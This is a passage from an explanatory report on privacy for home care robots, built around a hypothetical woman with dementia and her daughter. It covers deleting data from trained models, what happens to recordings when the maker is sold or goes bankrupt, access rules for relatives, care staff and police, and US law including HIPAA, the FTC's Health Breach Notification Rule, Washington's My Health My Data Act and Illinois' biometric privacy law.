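The robot's storage matters most when the robot moves to another household, as it will under Taiwan's rental scheme or a monthly subscription to NEO. In 2021 Dennis Giese and Guevara Noubir of Northeastern University examined 86 used Amazon Echo Dot speakers. The previous owners had not reset most of them, and even after a reset the researchers could recover passwords from the memory chips. Encrypting the robot's storage and destroying the key at each reset would largely solve this problem.

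Backups mostly delay deletion. If a company copies its servers every night and keeps each copy for 90 days, a video that Anna deletes on 1 March will stay in the backups until the end of May. That is tolerable if the company discloses the delay and doesn't restore the video by mistake.

#### Why models are the hardest

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training changes them in small steps, each based on a batch of examples:

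new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient is a number that shows which way to change the weight to reduce the model's error on that batch. If a picture of Ruth is in batch 1,000, it changes the weights slightly. Every later gradient then comes out slightly different, because the software calculates it with the changed weights. Engineers can't simply subtract her contribution at the end, because it has affected every later update.

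The sure way to remove the influence of her recordings is to retrain the model without them, but this takes a lot of computing for a large model and is impractical for every request. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers, so that a deletion meant retraining only one of them. On a simple dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than retraining everything, but on a demanding image task it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell a little. Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the data. They are quicker, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked.

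How much this matters depends on what the model produces. A model that outputs only arm movements is unlikely to reveal what Ruth looks like. A model that generates pictures might, and 1X's latest system is built around a video model. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the image generator Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly. The success rate was tiny, since they had concentrated on the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data, and repetition seems to have been a large part of the cause. That is worrying for home robots, which film the same person in the same bathroom every day.

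Regulators can order companies to delete models, as the Ring case shows. But if deletion was "technically infeasible", Ring's chief executive could give a sworn explanation instead. The order also covered only models that Ring could reasonably identify as having come from the recordings. A company that keeps no list of which recordings trained which model could therefore have less to delete, so makers of care robots should have to keep one.

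Removing a recording is much easier before training. A maker could hold each recording of intimate care for, say, 30 days before letting engineers use it. If Anna changed her mind in that time, or Ruth became distressed when someone mentioned the recordings, the maker would only have to delete the files.

### When the maker is sold or goes bankrupt

A recording can outlast the company that made promises about it. Fortune (2025) reported that iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that was its main manufacturer and lender. When the sale closed on 23 January 2026, iRobot (2026) announced that it had set up a US subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to look after data protection. TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* reports that the safeguards also extend to customers elsewhere, including Europe.

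Picea bought all of iRobot's shares, so iRobot still holds its customers' data but has a new owner. A promise never to sell customer data would not have prevented the change of owner, because nobody sold the data itself. iRobot calls the new subsidiary independent, but how independent it is depends on whether Picea can overrule or replace the people who run it.

In other bankruptcies, the data passes to a new company. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and in July sold its business, including its customers' genetic data, for $305 million to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia had sued in June to stop a sale without customers' consent. TTAM promised to keep honouring requests to delete data.

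Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, an AI companion service, had announced its bankruptcy. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and that user data would be transferred too, except the accounts and data of people under 18. A care robot company could likewise exclude recordings of people who have dementia, who also need more protection, or delete them before the auction.

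US bankruptcy law gives some protection if a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders. The company then can't sell the data in breach of that policy unless the court has an independent privacy ombudsman appointed and then approves the sale. This check doesn't apply if the policy already permits such transfers. Under 1X's current policy, "your information may be sold or transferred" in a bankruptcy or sale. If the same sentence appears in the terms for NEO, it could matter more than 1X's assurance that it doesn't sell what the robot records. 1X can also transfer its rights under the pre-order terms to another company without asking the buyer, while the buyer needs 1X's written consent to transfer theirs.

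If the maker fails, the robot may also lose some or all of its functions. Fortune's report suggested that Roombas would at worst keep cleaning without an app or a cloud connection. A robot that needs the company's servers to plan a wash, or its operators to finish one, might stop working altogether. Ruth would then have to rely on the aide and Anna again, and any deletion request would go to whoever was winding up the company. Anna would do better to ask for old recordings to be deleted regularly, while the company still has staff to do it.

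## Access by relatives, care agencies and the police

Most people who look at a care robot's data will have the household's permission. They include a daughter using the app, an aide checking how the night went, and an agency billing for a visit. Each may have a good reason to look, but the same access can let them spy on one another or overrule the person receiving care. Police officers and courts may also want the data, and they don't always need the household's agreement.

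### What each person needs to see

Anna needs to know within minutes if Ruth falls at night, and a rising number of toilet visits may help her notice an infection. She doesn't need pictures for either. If the app also offers live video, she can watch her mother on the toilet, or tell the aide through the robot's speaker that the water is too hot. She will also see Ruth take small risks, such as walking to the bathroom without waiting for the robot, and may forbid them. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Porwal and colleagues) cites an ethnographic study of people with dementia and their carers in which sensors and fall detectors led carers to restrict the person's movements, take away privileges and visit less often.

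A wife who nurses her husband already sees most of what a care robot would record, so she would learn little from its records. In a violent relationship, however, an abuser can learn a great deal from them. A 2018 study by Diana Freed and colleagues drew on 89 people, some of them survivors of partner abuse and others professionals who help survivors. Many abusers had needed no technical skill because they owned the device or the account, or forced their partner to hand over the password. A care robot would be useful to such an abuser because it records who has visited, and the victim may depend on it too much to switch it off.

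The aide needs to know how Ruth slept, whether she refused a wash and where her skin is sore. Anna may also want to check on the aide, since neglect or rough handling is hard to discover when the only witness has dementia. But video of every visit would show how fast the aide works and what she chats about. For *Monitored and Cared for at Home*, Tian, Duong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 older people, 23 paid carers and 17 relatives in German-speaking Switzerland. One home carer said she enters a client's home as a guest and objected to being visible on video there. Another said her colleagues found filming very hard to accept.

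Secret recording may also be illegal. US federal law generally forbids recording a private conversation unless at least one participant agrees, and some states require everyone to agree. Anna isn't part of Ruth's conversations with the aide, so she should tell the aide about the microphones before the first shift.

A care agency needs much less data than a robot could send it. When Medicaid (the public insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes) pays for personal care, the law already requires an electronic record of each visit that shows the service, who received it, who gave it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. With video, a manager could also time each wash and cut the visits that run long.

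A nurse may need a few weeks of temperature readings and a photograph of a pressure sore, which the aide can take, but she doesn't need a live view. She may not want every automatic alert either, because about nine in ten alerts from the urinary infection detector that Alexander Capstick's team tested would probably be wrong.

Insurers have the most obvious conflict of interest. Many American long-term care policies pay once a person has needed substantial help with at least two of six daily activities for 90 days, or has severe cognitive impairment. A robot's log could help someone prove that she qualifies, but it would also show the mornings when she got to the toilet unaided, and the insurer could use those to dispute her claim.

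### Whom older people would let in

Potential users of home monitoring systems may care more about who gets the data than about which sensors collect it, though engineers have put a lot of work into replacing cameras with less revealing sensors. In a questionnaire reported in *Privacy Perceptions in Ambient Assisted Living*, 86 people, half of them over 50, judged what mattered most for privacy in these systems. Who has access came first by a wide margin, and the type of sensor was among the least important features.

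The people Tian and colleagues interviewed would generally share data with health workers, paid carers, police officers and relatives they got on with, if the older person had agreed beforehand. They ruled out insurers, banks, churches and private companies, which would exclude the robot's maker, the organisation most likely to hold the data. Replacing the picture with an outline did not reassure everyone. One older man asked who could tell him that the system really showed only a shadow image.

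*Older Adults’ Perspectives of Smart Technologies to Support Aging at Home* describes a discussion forum in Playford, South Australia, where a woman asked who would control the robot "while they are washing you". The facilitator told her that it would have learned how to wash her and would have no contact with the outside world, and she said that was all right. That assurance would be false for a robot that calls a remote operator when it gets stuck.

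Berridge and colleagues asked 825 American adults, 496 of them over 64, about technology that a "primary support person" might use to look after them. The survey took place in June 2020. In normal times, 62 per cent would be comfortable with a video robot that this person could drive around their home, and during a pandemic 73 per cent would. Most wanted control over it as well:

| Control option | Rated very or extremely important |
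|---|---|
| Pausing the technology when they want privacy | 94% |
| Deciding when the video robot is on | 88% |
| Trying the technology before keeping it | 84% |
| Reminders of what it collects | 76% |
| Being asked whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

The 201 people who reported memory problems did not differ significantly from the others in how they rated these options. This is relevant to Ruth, although people who can complete an online survey probably have milder memory problems than hers. The sample was also 96 per cent white, and three quarters of respondents had a degree.

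People who want control over their data may still accept the technology. *The Influence of Privacy on the Acceptance of Technologies for Assisted Living* surveyed 1,296 older people in the Netherlands and found that the prospect of living safely and independently outweighed their privacy concerns, although those concerns still made their attitudes to the technology more negative.

### Where relatives and older people differ

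Relatives tend to be more comfortable with monitoring than the people they would monitor are. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports two US surveys from March 2026, one of 1,000 people aged 55 or over and one of 1,005 carers, in which respondents read descriptions of invented products. For an AI companion that let carers look in through the camera on a smart television, 43.9 per cent of carers would feel comfortable, compared with 28.5 per cent of the older people. The figures were closer for a pill dispenser that alerts carers to missed doses, at 53.6 per cent of carers and 45.0 per cent of older people.

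Wrigley also found that 68.8 per cent of the older people shared no passwords with their helpers, while 65 per cent of carers held at least some of the logins of the person they helped. She calls this a paradox that undermines individual consent. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because the carers were not describing the older people surveyed, who were 68 on average and many of whom presumably needed little help.

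Wrigley also writes that about 79 per cent of older adults reject the idea of a carer consenting for them. This figure is weaker because the published questionnaire asked whether a carer had ever done so, which can't show whether older adults would object. Three quarters of carers said that the older person had never wanted to withdraw consent to data sharing. This might mean that people were content, or that they didn't know they could withdraw it.

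Most of the Swiss relatives thought it acceptable for family carers to see the data, but one called it a grey zone because a parent's health was generally none of her business. An older man said the same about his children knowing his whereabouts. Paid carers were also divided. One thought a camera would hardly reduce nursing home residents' privacy further, since staff already walk in after a brief knock. Another considered a resident's room off limits for video because nursing is already invasive enough.

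### What people do when somebody may be watching

Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home Monitored* (2012), tested behaviour as well as opinions. In a laboratory house at Indiana University, they asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to prepare a surprise party for somebody who might one day care for them, and to imagine that this person was monitoring them. Six had a camera on the wall, six had a robot that stood still, and six had a robot that followed them around.

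Some people hid the flowers behind their backs, covered the camera or spoke vaguely on the phone. Four of the six with the wall camera did something like this, but only one of the six with each robot. The researchers had expected the moving robot to prompt the most hiding. Their reported p-value of 0.057 covers only differences in the direction they found. If the device made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely in either direction would occur about one time in nine, so the result is suggestive at best.

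The participants knew roughly what the robots could do, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why they hid less. Several assumed the carer would be on her way to the party and not watching. The robot was also close to the floor, while the camera looked down from a corner of the ceiling.

Caine and colleagues also asked how comfortable people would feel doing various activities at home with the device present. Comfort fell most for sex with a partner, followed by other intimate contact and taking a shower. For sex, it fell by half a point with the moving robot and by five points with the camera. They suggest that people may have thought they could send the robot out of the room. Ruth couldn't do that while being washed, because her robot has to be there to wash her.

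Most other studies ask about robots that people have only imagined. Tian and colleagues showed their participants pictures and a video. A 2021 survey by Delphine Reinhardt and colleagues asked 1,090 German-speaking people over 65 about mobile assistant robots, which hardly any of them can have owned. These answers could overstate or understate people's concerns. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a review in which people who had met real robots were more likely to view them positively. On the other hand, the Swiss participants raised few privacy concerns about robots, possibly because they didn't know what a robot records. None of these participants had a robot washing them, and such surveys are better evidence of what people value than of what they would tolerate after living with a robot for a year.

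### How access rules work

Few makers seem to offer users much choice over their data. In *Balancing personalization and privacy*, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on social robots for older people. Together, the interviewees listed 41 types of data that these robots use. Several described privacy as "all or nothing", meaning that the user accepts everything the robot collects or goes without the robot. One product manager had covered the camera with plastic when he had the robot at home, but he argued that people who bring such a robot into their house probably care less about privacy. Another interviewee had seen a group of older people refuse to let any data leave the robot, then relax once they could decide which data went to whom.

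An access system can let people choose who sees the robot's data. When somebody asks for data, the system checks who is asking, what they want to see, and whether the conditions for seeing it are met. It refuses any request that no rule allows. In *Rules for Robots* (Xi and Oehlberg, 2026), six Canadians aged 71 to 82 helped design such a system and wanted it to refuse by default. One said, "The default is don't reveal," and expected to loosen the rules gradually, as he would with a new acquaintance.

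Most access rules are based on roles. The system gives permissions to the role "aide on duty" and assigns that role to whoever is working, so a replacement aide doesn't need her own set of rules. Each assignment needs an end date, or an aide who left in March may still have access in November.

Purposes are harder to enforce, because software can't detect why Anna is looking. Whoever writes the rule has to turn the purpose into a condition the system can check. For example, "to respond to a fall" might become "for ten minutes after a fall alert that Ruth hasn't answered".

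Access rules need an exception for emergencies. One of Xi and Oehlberg's participants wrote a story in which a woman collapses and her robot, following her rules, won't tell the paramedics what medication she takes. She changes the rules once she is home from hospital. Many hospital record systems let a doctor override a refusal of access by giving a reason, which somebody reviews later. A robot could give an ambulance crew the same option.

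A log like the one for remote operators should also record access by relatives and care staff, including requests the system refused. Ruth can't read a long list, but the robot could tell her each evening how many times Anna checked on her. Anna must not be able to edit the log either.

Alerts often remove the need to look at images. After a possible fall, the robot would ask Ruth whether she is all right. If she didn't answer within a minute, it would alert the aide or Anna, and only then offer a picture. Anna would learn about the fall without being able to watch the ordinary evening before it.

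If the robot answers anyone who speaks to it, people can get around all of these controls by asking it questions. Older people in *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* wanted the robot to know whom it was talking to before it revealed anything. They imagined another resident of a retirement home asking it what Karin had just said. Until a robot can recognise voices reliably, it would be safer for it to discuss Ruth's care only with someone who has signed in.

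### A rule set for Ruth's home

| Who | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Everything the robot keeps about her, read aloud if she asks | Always |
| Anna | Alerts, weekly totals of toilet visits and refused washes, the access log | Always |
| Anna, after an unanswered alert | A picture with Ruth's body masked | For ten minutes |
| Aide | Care notes from the past week, including sore places and refusals | During her shift |
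| Care agency | Start and end of each visit, and the tasks done | Until the bill is settled |
| Nurse | Temperature and toilet trends, and photographs taken for her | For 14 days after each referral |
| Other relatives | A daily message that Ruth is up, if she is happy for them to have it | Until Ruth or Anna stops it |
| Insurer | A written summary that Anna has read first | Once per claim |

Nobody gets live video of a wash or a toilet visit. A remote operator, if the household accepts one, would need separate rules.

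Ruth needs a pause button that she can reach. For an hour, it should stop all sharing except fall alerts. Anna may worry that Ruth will press it by accident, but an hour without weekly statistics does no harm.

Anna controls the settings, so she could give herself more access. One of Xi and Oehlberg's participants suggested having a second person as a witness when control passes to someone else. Ruth's household could adopt this by naming a family friend who gets a message whenever Anna widens anyone's access, including her own. The message wouldn't stop her, but she would have to explain the change.

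These rules can make suspected abuse harder to investigate. If Ruth has a bruise and Anna suspects the aide, there is no video to check, and the robot's touch record would contain little information about the aide. The robot could keep that record for 30 days and release it only after telling both women. A family with a specific suspicion might reasonably want a camera for a limited time, but should get legal advice first.

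### When the police or a court want the data

American police can get a robot's data from its maker, from the family or from the machine itself.

The main federal law on police access to data that a company holds is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets stricter requirements for more revealing data. Officers can use a subpoena to get basic details such as a customer's name, address, means of payment and connection times. They need a court order based on specific facts to get other records, such as whom the customer has exchanged messages with. To get the contents of recordings, they generally need a search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The Act allows access to some contents without a warrant, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires one for emails, and large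 companies now insist on a warrant.

It is unclear how the Act would treat a robot's task log, or whether it covers every robot maker. A prosecutor might argue that a log entry such as "toilet, 03:10, assisted" is a business record, not the content of a communication, and that officers could therefore get it without a warrant. Two Supreme Court decisions support requiring a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required one to aim a thermal camera at a house, and Justice Antonin Scalia noted that such a device might reveal when the lady of the house takes her bath. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required one for a week or more of phone location records, even though a phone company held them.

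Officers with a warrant for the house can also take the robot and search its storage. On-device processing protects Ruth only if the robot has already deleted the pictures. She would have no help getting to the toilet while the police kept the robot.

Live listening is harder to authorise. Officers need a wiretap order, which is available only for listed crimes and when other methods have failed or would probably fail. An order lasts up to 30 days and can be renewed. Several appeals courts demand similar conditions for secret video indoors. In 2003 one of them ruled that the FBI could not make a company eavesdrop through a car's emergency assistance system, because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. A robot maker could argue the same if eavesdropping prevented its robot from calling for help, but probably not if the robot worked normally.

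In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the Act lets a company hand over data without an order. The company decides whether the emergency is real. Ring told Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that it had given police footage this way 11 times that year, without the owners' consent.

Police can also ask the owner for recordings. Ring withdrew a tool for making such requests through its Neighbors app in 2024, but introduced another way to make them in 2025, with the police technology company Axon. If Anna agreed, officers would not need a warrant for recordings in her account, even those showing only her mother.

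Police access to device data sometimes serves the interests of the person recorded. In Connecticut, Connie Dabate's Fitbit recorded her walking after the time her husband said an intruder had shot her, and a jury convicted him of her murder in 2022. In Arkansas, police investigating a death at James Bates's home in 2015 sought recordings from his Amazon Echo. Amazon resisted until Bates agreed to release them, and prosecutors later dropped the case. They had also relied on data from his smart water meter, which suggests that a robot's log of when it ran the taps could become evidence too.

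Camera companies' promises about police access differ mainly on emergencies. In 2022 Apple, Arlo, Wyze and Anker, which owns Eufy, told the technology site CNET that they would not give police camera footage without a warrant or court order, while Google and Ring reserved the right to do so in an emergency. End-to-end encryption makes a promise like Apple's easier to trust, because the company has no readable footage to hand over. 1X's privacy policy doesn't cover video from its NEO robot, so a buyer can't learn from it how the company would respond to a warrant for that video.

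If Anna's brother challenged her authority over their mother's care in civil court, the Act would generally stop him from using a subpoena to get recordings from a company it covers. But a judge could order Anna to download them from her own account and hand them over.

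## Health privacy law in the United States

In the United States, the legal protection for footage of a person bathing depends mainly on who supplied the robot, and hardly at all on how intimate the footage is. If a home health agency that bills Medicare supplies the robot, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, restricts what the agency and the robot's maker may do with the images. If someone buys the same robot privately, HIPAA doesn't apply, and the maker's terms govern most uses of the images.

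### Whom the federal law covers

The US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces. HHS's *Covered Entities* lists three kinds of organisation that must comply: health plans, clearinghouses that convert health records between formats, and health care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. HIPAA also binds their business associates, the outside companies that handle health information for them. Much like a processor in European law, a business associate works under a written contract that sets out what it may do, and it is directly liable for breaking some of the rules.

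HIPAA applies only to certain parties. *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, gives the example of a prescription list. HIPAA protects the pharmacy's copy but not the same list in an app that the customer used to find a discount.

A robot that a family buys usually falls outside HIPAA because its maker doesn't treat patients, bill insurers, or work for anyone who does. Advertising it as a care robot doesn't change this. If a family member emails the doctor the robot's picture of a pressure sore, HIPAA protects the doctor's copy but not the copy on the maker's server.

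Where HIPAA applies, organisations can use health information for treatment, payment or health care operations without the patient's consent, according to The HIPAA Journal. Operations include staff training and quality reviews, so a supervisor could watch a recording of Ruth's wash to assess the aide, but only if the review needed the video. Selling the recording or using it for marketing requires written authorisation. Patients can get copies of their records and ask for corrections.

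A robot maker that works as a business associate can't train its next model on an agency's identifiable recordings, because that would serve the maker's own purposes. But the contract may let it remove identifying details first, and HIPAA doesn't protect the de-identified recordings. One approved method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates, serial numbers and full-face photographs. A close-up of Ruth's back contains none of these once the maker removes the name and date from the file, so the maker could probably use it without asking anyone.

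### Agencies that families pay out of pocket

Medicare covers help with washing only alongside skilled nursing or therapy, so many families pay for it themselves. Private payment alone doesn't exempt an agency from HIPAA. Under the test in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Covered Entity Charts*, HIPAA covers an agency if it provides health care in the normal course of business and sends covered transactions electronically. These transactions include claims to a health plan and inquiries about whether a plan will pay.

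Help with washing probably counts as health care, because HIPAA's definition includes "maintenance" care and care that relates to a person's "functional status". A company that only sends cleaners and companions probably doesn't provide health care.

For most agencies, HIPAA coverage depends on whether they send claims to health plans electronically. A company that only invoices families sends no such claims, so HIPAA doesn't cover it. Emailing the invoices doesn't change this, since Ohio State University notes that using electronic technology isn't enough on its own. However, CMS's charts generally treat companies that issue long-term care policies as health plans. If the agency bills Ruth's long-term care insurer electronically, or pays a billing service to do it, HIPAA probably covers the agency, including its records about clients who pay cash. If Anna pays the bill and claims the money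 back herself, the agency hasn't sent a claim. She can't tell from the brochure whether HIPAA covers the agency, so she should ask.

### Ruth's robot by four routes

If Anna buys the robot, the maker can show the footage to anyone its terms allow, including remote operators and labelling companies, unless consumer protection law or state law prohibits it.

If a Medicare home health agency supplies the robot as part of a patient's care, the recordings are protected health information under HIPAA, and the maker is a business associate if it stores or views them for the agency. HIPAA allows the maker's operators to watch the patient being washed when the service requires it. The app could weaken this protection if a family caregiver has to open her own account with the maker, because the maker may then argue that it got the data from her and not from the agency, and that HIPAA therefore doesn't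 apply to its copy.

If a private-pay company outside HIPAA sent the same robot and aide, only state law and its contract with Anna would limit who watches. Some states license home care agencies and require confidentiality, but probably few of those rules were written with bathroom video in mind. Anna can't rely on a "HIPAA compliant" badge either. The FTC accused GoodRx, a prescription discount company, of displaying a seal that falsely suggested compliance.

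Federally funded university studies, like the robot project in Durham, New Hampshire, must follow the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people. An ethics board reviews the study, and participants or their legal representatives sign a consent form that explains how researchers will keep records confidential. HIPAA may also apply if the researchers work in a university hospital. Accountable's *Who Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule Apply To?* explains that an organisation with mixed functions can designate which of its parts HIPAA covers. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health also gets a certificate of confidentiality, which generally stops researchers from giving identifiable data to a court without the participant's consent. The robot's maker may still collect telemetry under its own terms unless the university has turned telemetry off.

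| How Ruth gets the robot | Main law | Who may see the bath footage | Whom the holder must tell about a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna buys it | Consumer protection and state privacy law | Anyone the maker's terms allow, within state law | Ruth, the FTC and sometimes the media, if the FTC's breach rule covers the robot | Complaint to the FTC or state attorney general, and a lawsuit in some states |
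| Medicare home health agency | HIPAA | Agency and maker staff who need it for care, payment or operations | Ruth within 60 days, HHS, and the media if the breach affects more than 500 people in a state | Complaint to HHS or the attorney general, but no lawsuit under HIPAA itself |
| Private-pay care company | HIPAA if it bills health plans electronically, otherwise consumer, state and licensing law | Anyone the contract allows, unless HIPAA applies | As in the first row, or the second if HIPAA applies | As in the first or second row, plus a claim for breach of contract |
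| University study | The Common Rule | The people the consent form describes | The ethics board, and Ruth if the form or state law requires it | Withdrawal, or a complaint to the ethics board or the federal research protection office |

Every state also has a general data breach law, but these laws mostly protect names combined with details such as account numbers or, in some states, medical information. They may not apply to a leaked nude picture with no name attached.

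State attorneys general can enforce HIPAA as well as state law. Mondaq's *State AG News* (2026) reports that Comstar, an ambulance billing company, agreed to pay $515,000 in Massachusetts over a breach of patient data and must now comply with HIPAA and several state laws. A business associate that stores bathing video could face a similar case.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

If Anna buys a robot, her main federal protection is the FTC's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which it used against Ring. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

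Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness, since the FTC can compare a company's promises with its conduct. This helps Ruth if the maker lies, but much less if it discloses what it does. Tau Robotics states in its terms that a person controls its cleaning robot, so the FTC would struggle to show that the company hid the operator and would have to argue that the practice is unfair. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first offence under its power over deceptive and unfair practices.

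The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek fines under its *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), which applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. Under amendments that took effect on 29 July 2024, such a record must be technically able to draw information from more than one source and must be managed by or primarily for the person it describes. The amendments also clarify that the rule covers many health apps and connected devices.

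Ruth's robot is probably covered by the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, because it tracks toilet visits and combines its own sensor readings with whatever Anna enters in the app. AHIMA's *FAQ FTC Health Breach Notification Final Rule*, from an association of health information professionals, includes services that track bodily functions and sleep, but adds that a product must relate "more than tangentially" to health. A general household humanoid such as 1X's NEO might not meet that test, even in a home where it reminds someone to use the toilet. This gives makers a reason to leave the word "care" out of their advertising.

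A company's own voluntary disclosure counts as a breach if the customer didn't authorise it, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule*. Passing pictures of Ruth to an advertiser would be a breach, and so would a labelling worker posting them online. The rule also presumes that someone who got into the data took it, unless the company has reliable evidence otherwise. A flaw like the one in DJI's vacuums could therefore require notices to thousands of families even if the person who found it copied nothing.

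A company covered by the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule must notify each affected person within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the company must tell the FTC at the same time, and if 500 or more of them live in one state, it must also tell the media there. *FTC Finalizes Changes to the Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) adds that the notice must normally identify the third parties that got the data. The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation in 2024, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). These requirements don't apply to data encrypted to HHS's standard, as long as the intruder doesn't have the key.

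The FTC brought its first two cases under its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million, and the developer of the ovulation app Premom. Both cases concerned health information the companies had shared with others. The rule does not require a company to ask before recording a bath or to delete the video afterwards.

### Washington's consent rule

Washington State does require companies to ask first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) calls the Act arguably the furthest-reaching consumer privacy law any state had passed. The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) covers information that identifies a person's physical or mental health status, including bodily functions, vital signs and conclusions that a company draws from other data. It protects Washington residents and anyone whose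 data a company collects in the state, and it applies to companies of any size.

The Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025) explains that a record of someone buying toilet paper ordinarily isn't health data under the state's My Health My Data Act, but information from an app that tracks digestion is. By that reasoning, the Act covers a robot's log entry such as "toilet, 03:10, assisted". A resident's joint positions are harder to classify, but they become health data if the company uses them to infer a tremor. The Act also treats a walking pattern as biometric data if it identifies someone.

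A company may collect health data only with the person's consent for a specific purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Anna requested the robot, not Ruth, so read literally, the second ground doesn't apply and the maker needs Ruth's consent even to run the robot. A court might well accept Anna's request as made on Ruth's behalf, since Anna has legal authority to act for Ruth, but the Act doesn't say this explicitly for consent.

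Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does an agreement obtained through a deceptive design. Sharing data with a third party needs a separate consent. But a labelling company that works on the maker's instructions is a processor, and passing recordings to a processor for a purpose already disclosed to the person isn't "sharing". A maker could therefore send recordings of Ruth's bath to annotators after a single consent that covered AI training. It would still have to limit access to the staff and contractors who need them.

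After receiving a deletion request, the maker must delete the data from its own systems within 45 days, a deadline it can extend once by another 45 days, and from backups within six months. It must also pass the request to everyone it shared the data with, and they must delete their copies. The Act doesn't mention AI models trained on the data.

Nobody may sell health data without a signed authorisation, which expires after a year and can't be a condition of service. A transfer in a merger or bankruptcy isn't a sale, but the new owner has to comply with the Act. Inherited duties don't always help people who have already been harmed, as the 23andMe bankruptcy shows. Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026) reports that a judge barred California in July from seeking money over a breach that exposed data on about 6.9 million customers,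 though the state could still seek other remedies.

The Act excludes people acting in an employment context, so it does not protect the aide when the robot films her at work. It also excludes information that HIPAA protects and most data from research with human participants.

### Lawsuits and the problem of injury

Washington residents can sue companies that break the state's My Health My Data Act. Cassaundra Maxwell filed the first such suit, against Amazon, on 10 February 2025, according to Orrick's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). Maxwell, who had used the online marketplace OfferUp, alleged that Amazon collected biometric data and location information that could show when someone was seeking health care. Amazon denied this and said it immediately discards any such data it receives by accident, according to Daily Fly's *Lawsuit Against Amazon Provides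 First Test of WA’s Health Data Privacy Law*. The case doesn't yet seem to have produced a ruling on what the Act means.

Ruth might have trouble with the same Act for another reason. Quarles' *Takeaways from First Washington My Health My Data Act Complaint* points out that claimants have to sue through the state's Consumer Protection Act and prove an injury. That law requires an injury to "business or property". If strangers saw pictures of Ruth in the bath, the harm would be humiliation, which is not an injury to either. Anna could perhaps claim the price of the robot.

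Federal courts also require proof of harm. In August 2026 a Maryland judge dismissed a case over a cyberattack on the company Healthcare Interactive because none of the 17 named claimants had tied a specific harm to the breach, according to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026).

People have had more success suing companies that sent their health data to someone else. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that a California judge agreed in October to approve a $59.5 million settlement over a period-tracking app that shared data with Google. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that a judge allowed a similar claim against a health technology company to proceed under federal and state wiretap laws. Wiretap laws cover the interception of communications, so they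 apply more readily to a robot that secretly passes on Ruth's conversations than to one that leaks silent video.

### Illinois and the robot that recognises faces

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of someone's face, hand, retina or iris. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over a violation without showing any further harm. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person no longer multiply the award.

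Illinois's biometric privacy law protects workers, unlike Washington's health data law, and employees who clocked in with a fingerprint have brought many of the cases under it. If a robot in Chicago learned to recognise the aide's face, its maker would need her signature as well as Ruth's or Anna's.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes photographs, so it protects a scan of a resident's face more strongly than a picture of her undressed. It also exempts information that health care providers capture from patients. The Act may not cover a robot that processes biometric data on the device. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over Apple's face and fingerprint recognition because the data stayed on customers' own devices and under their control.

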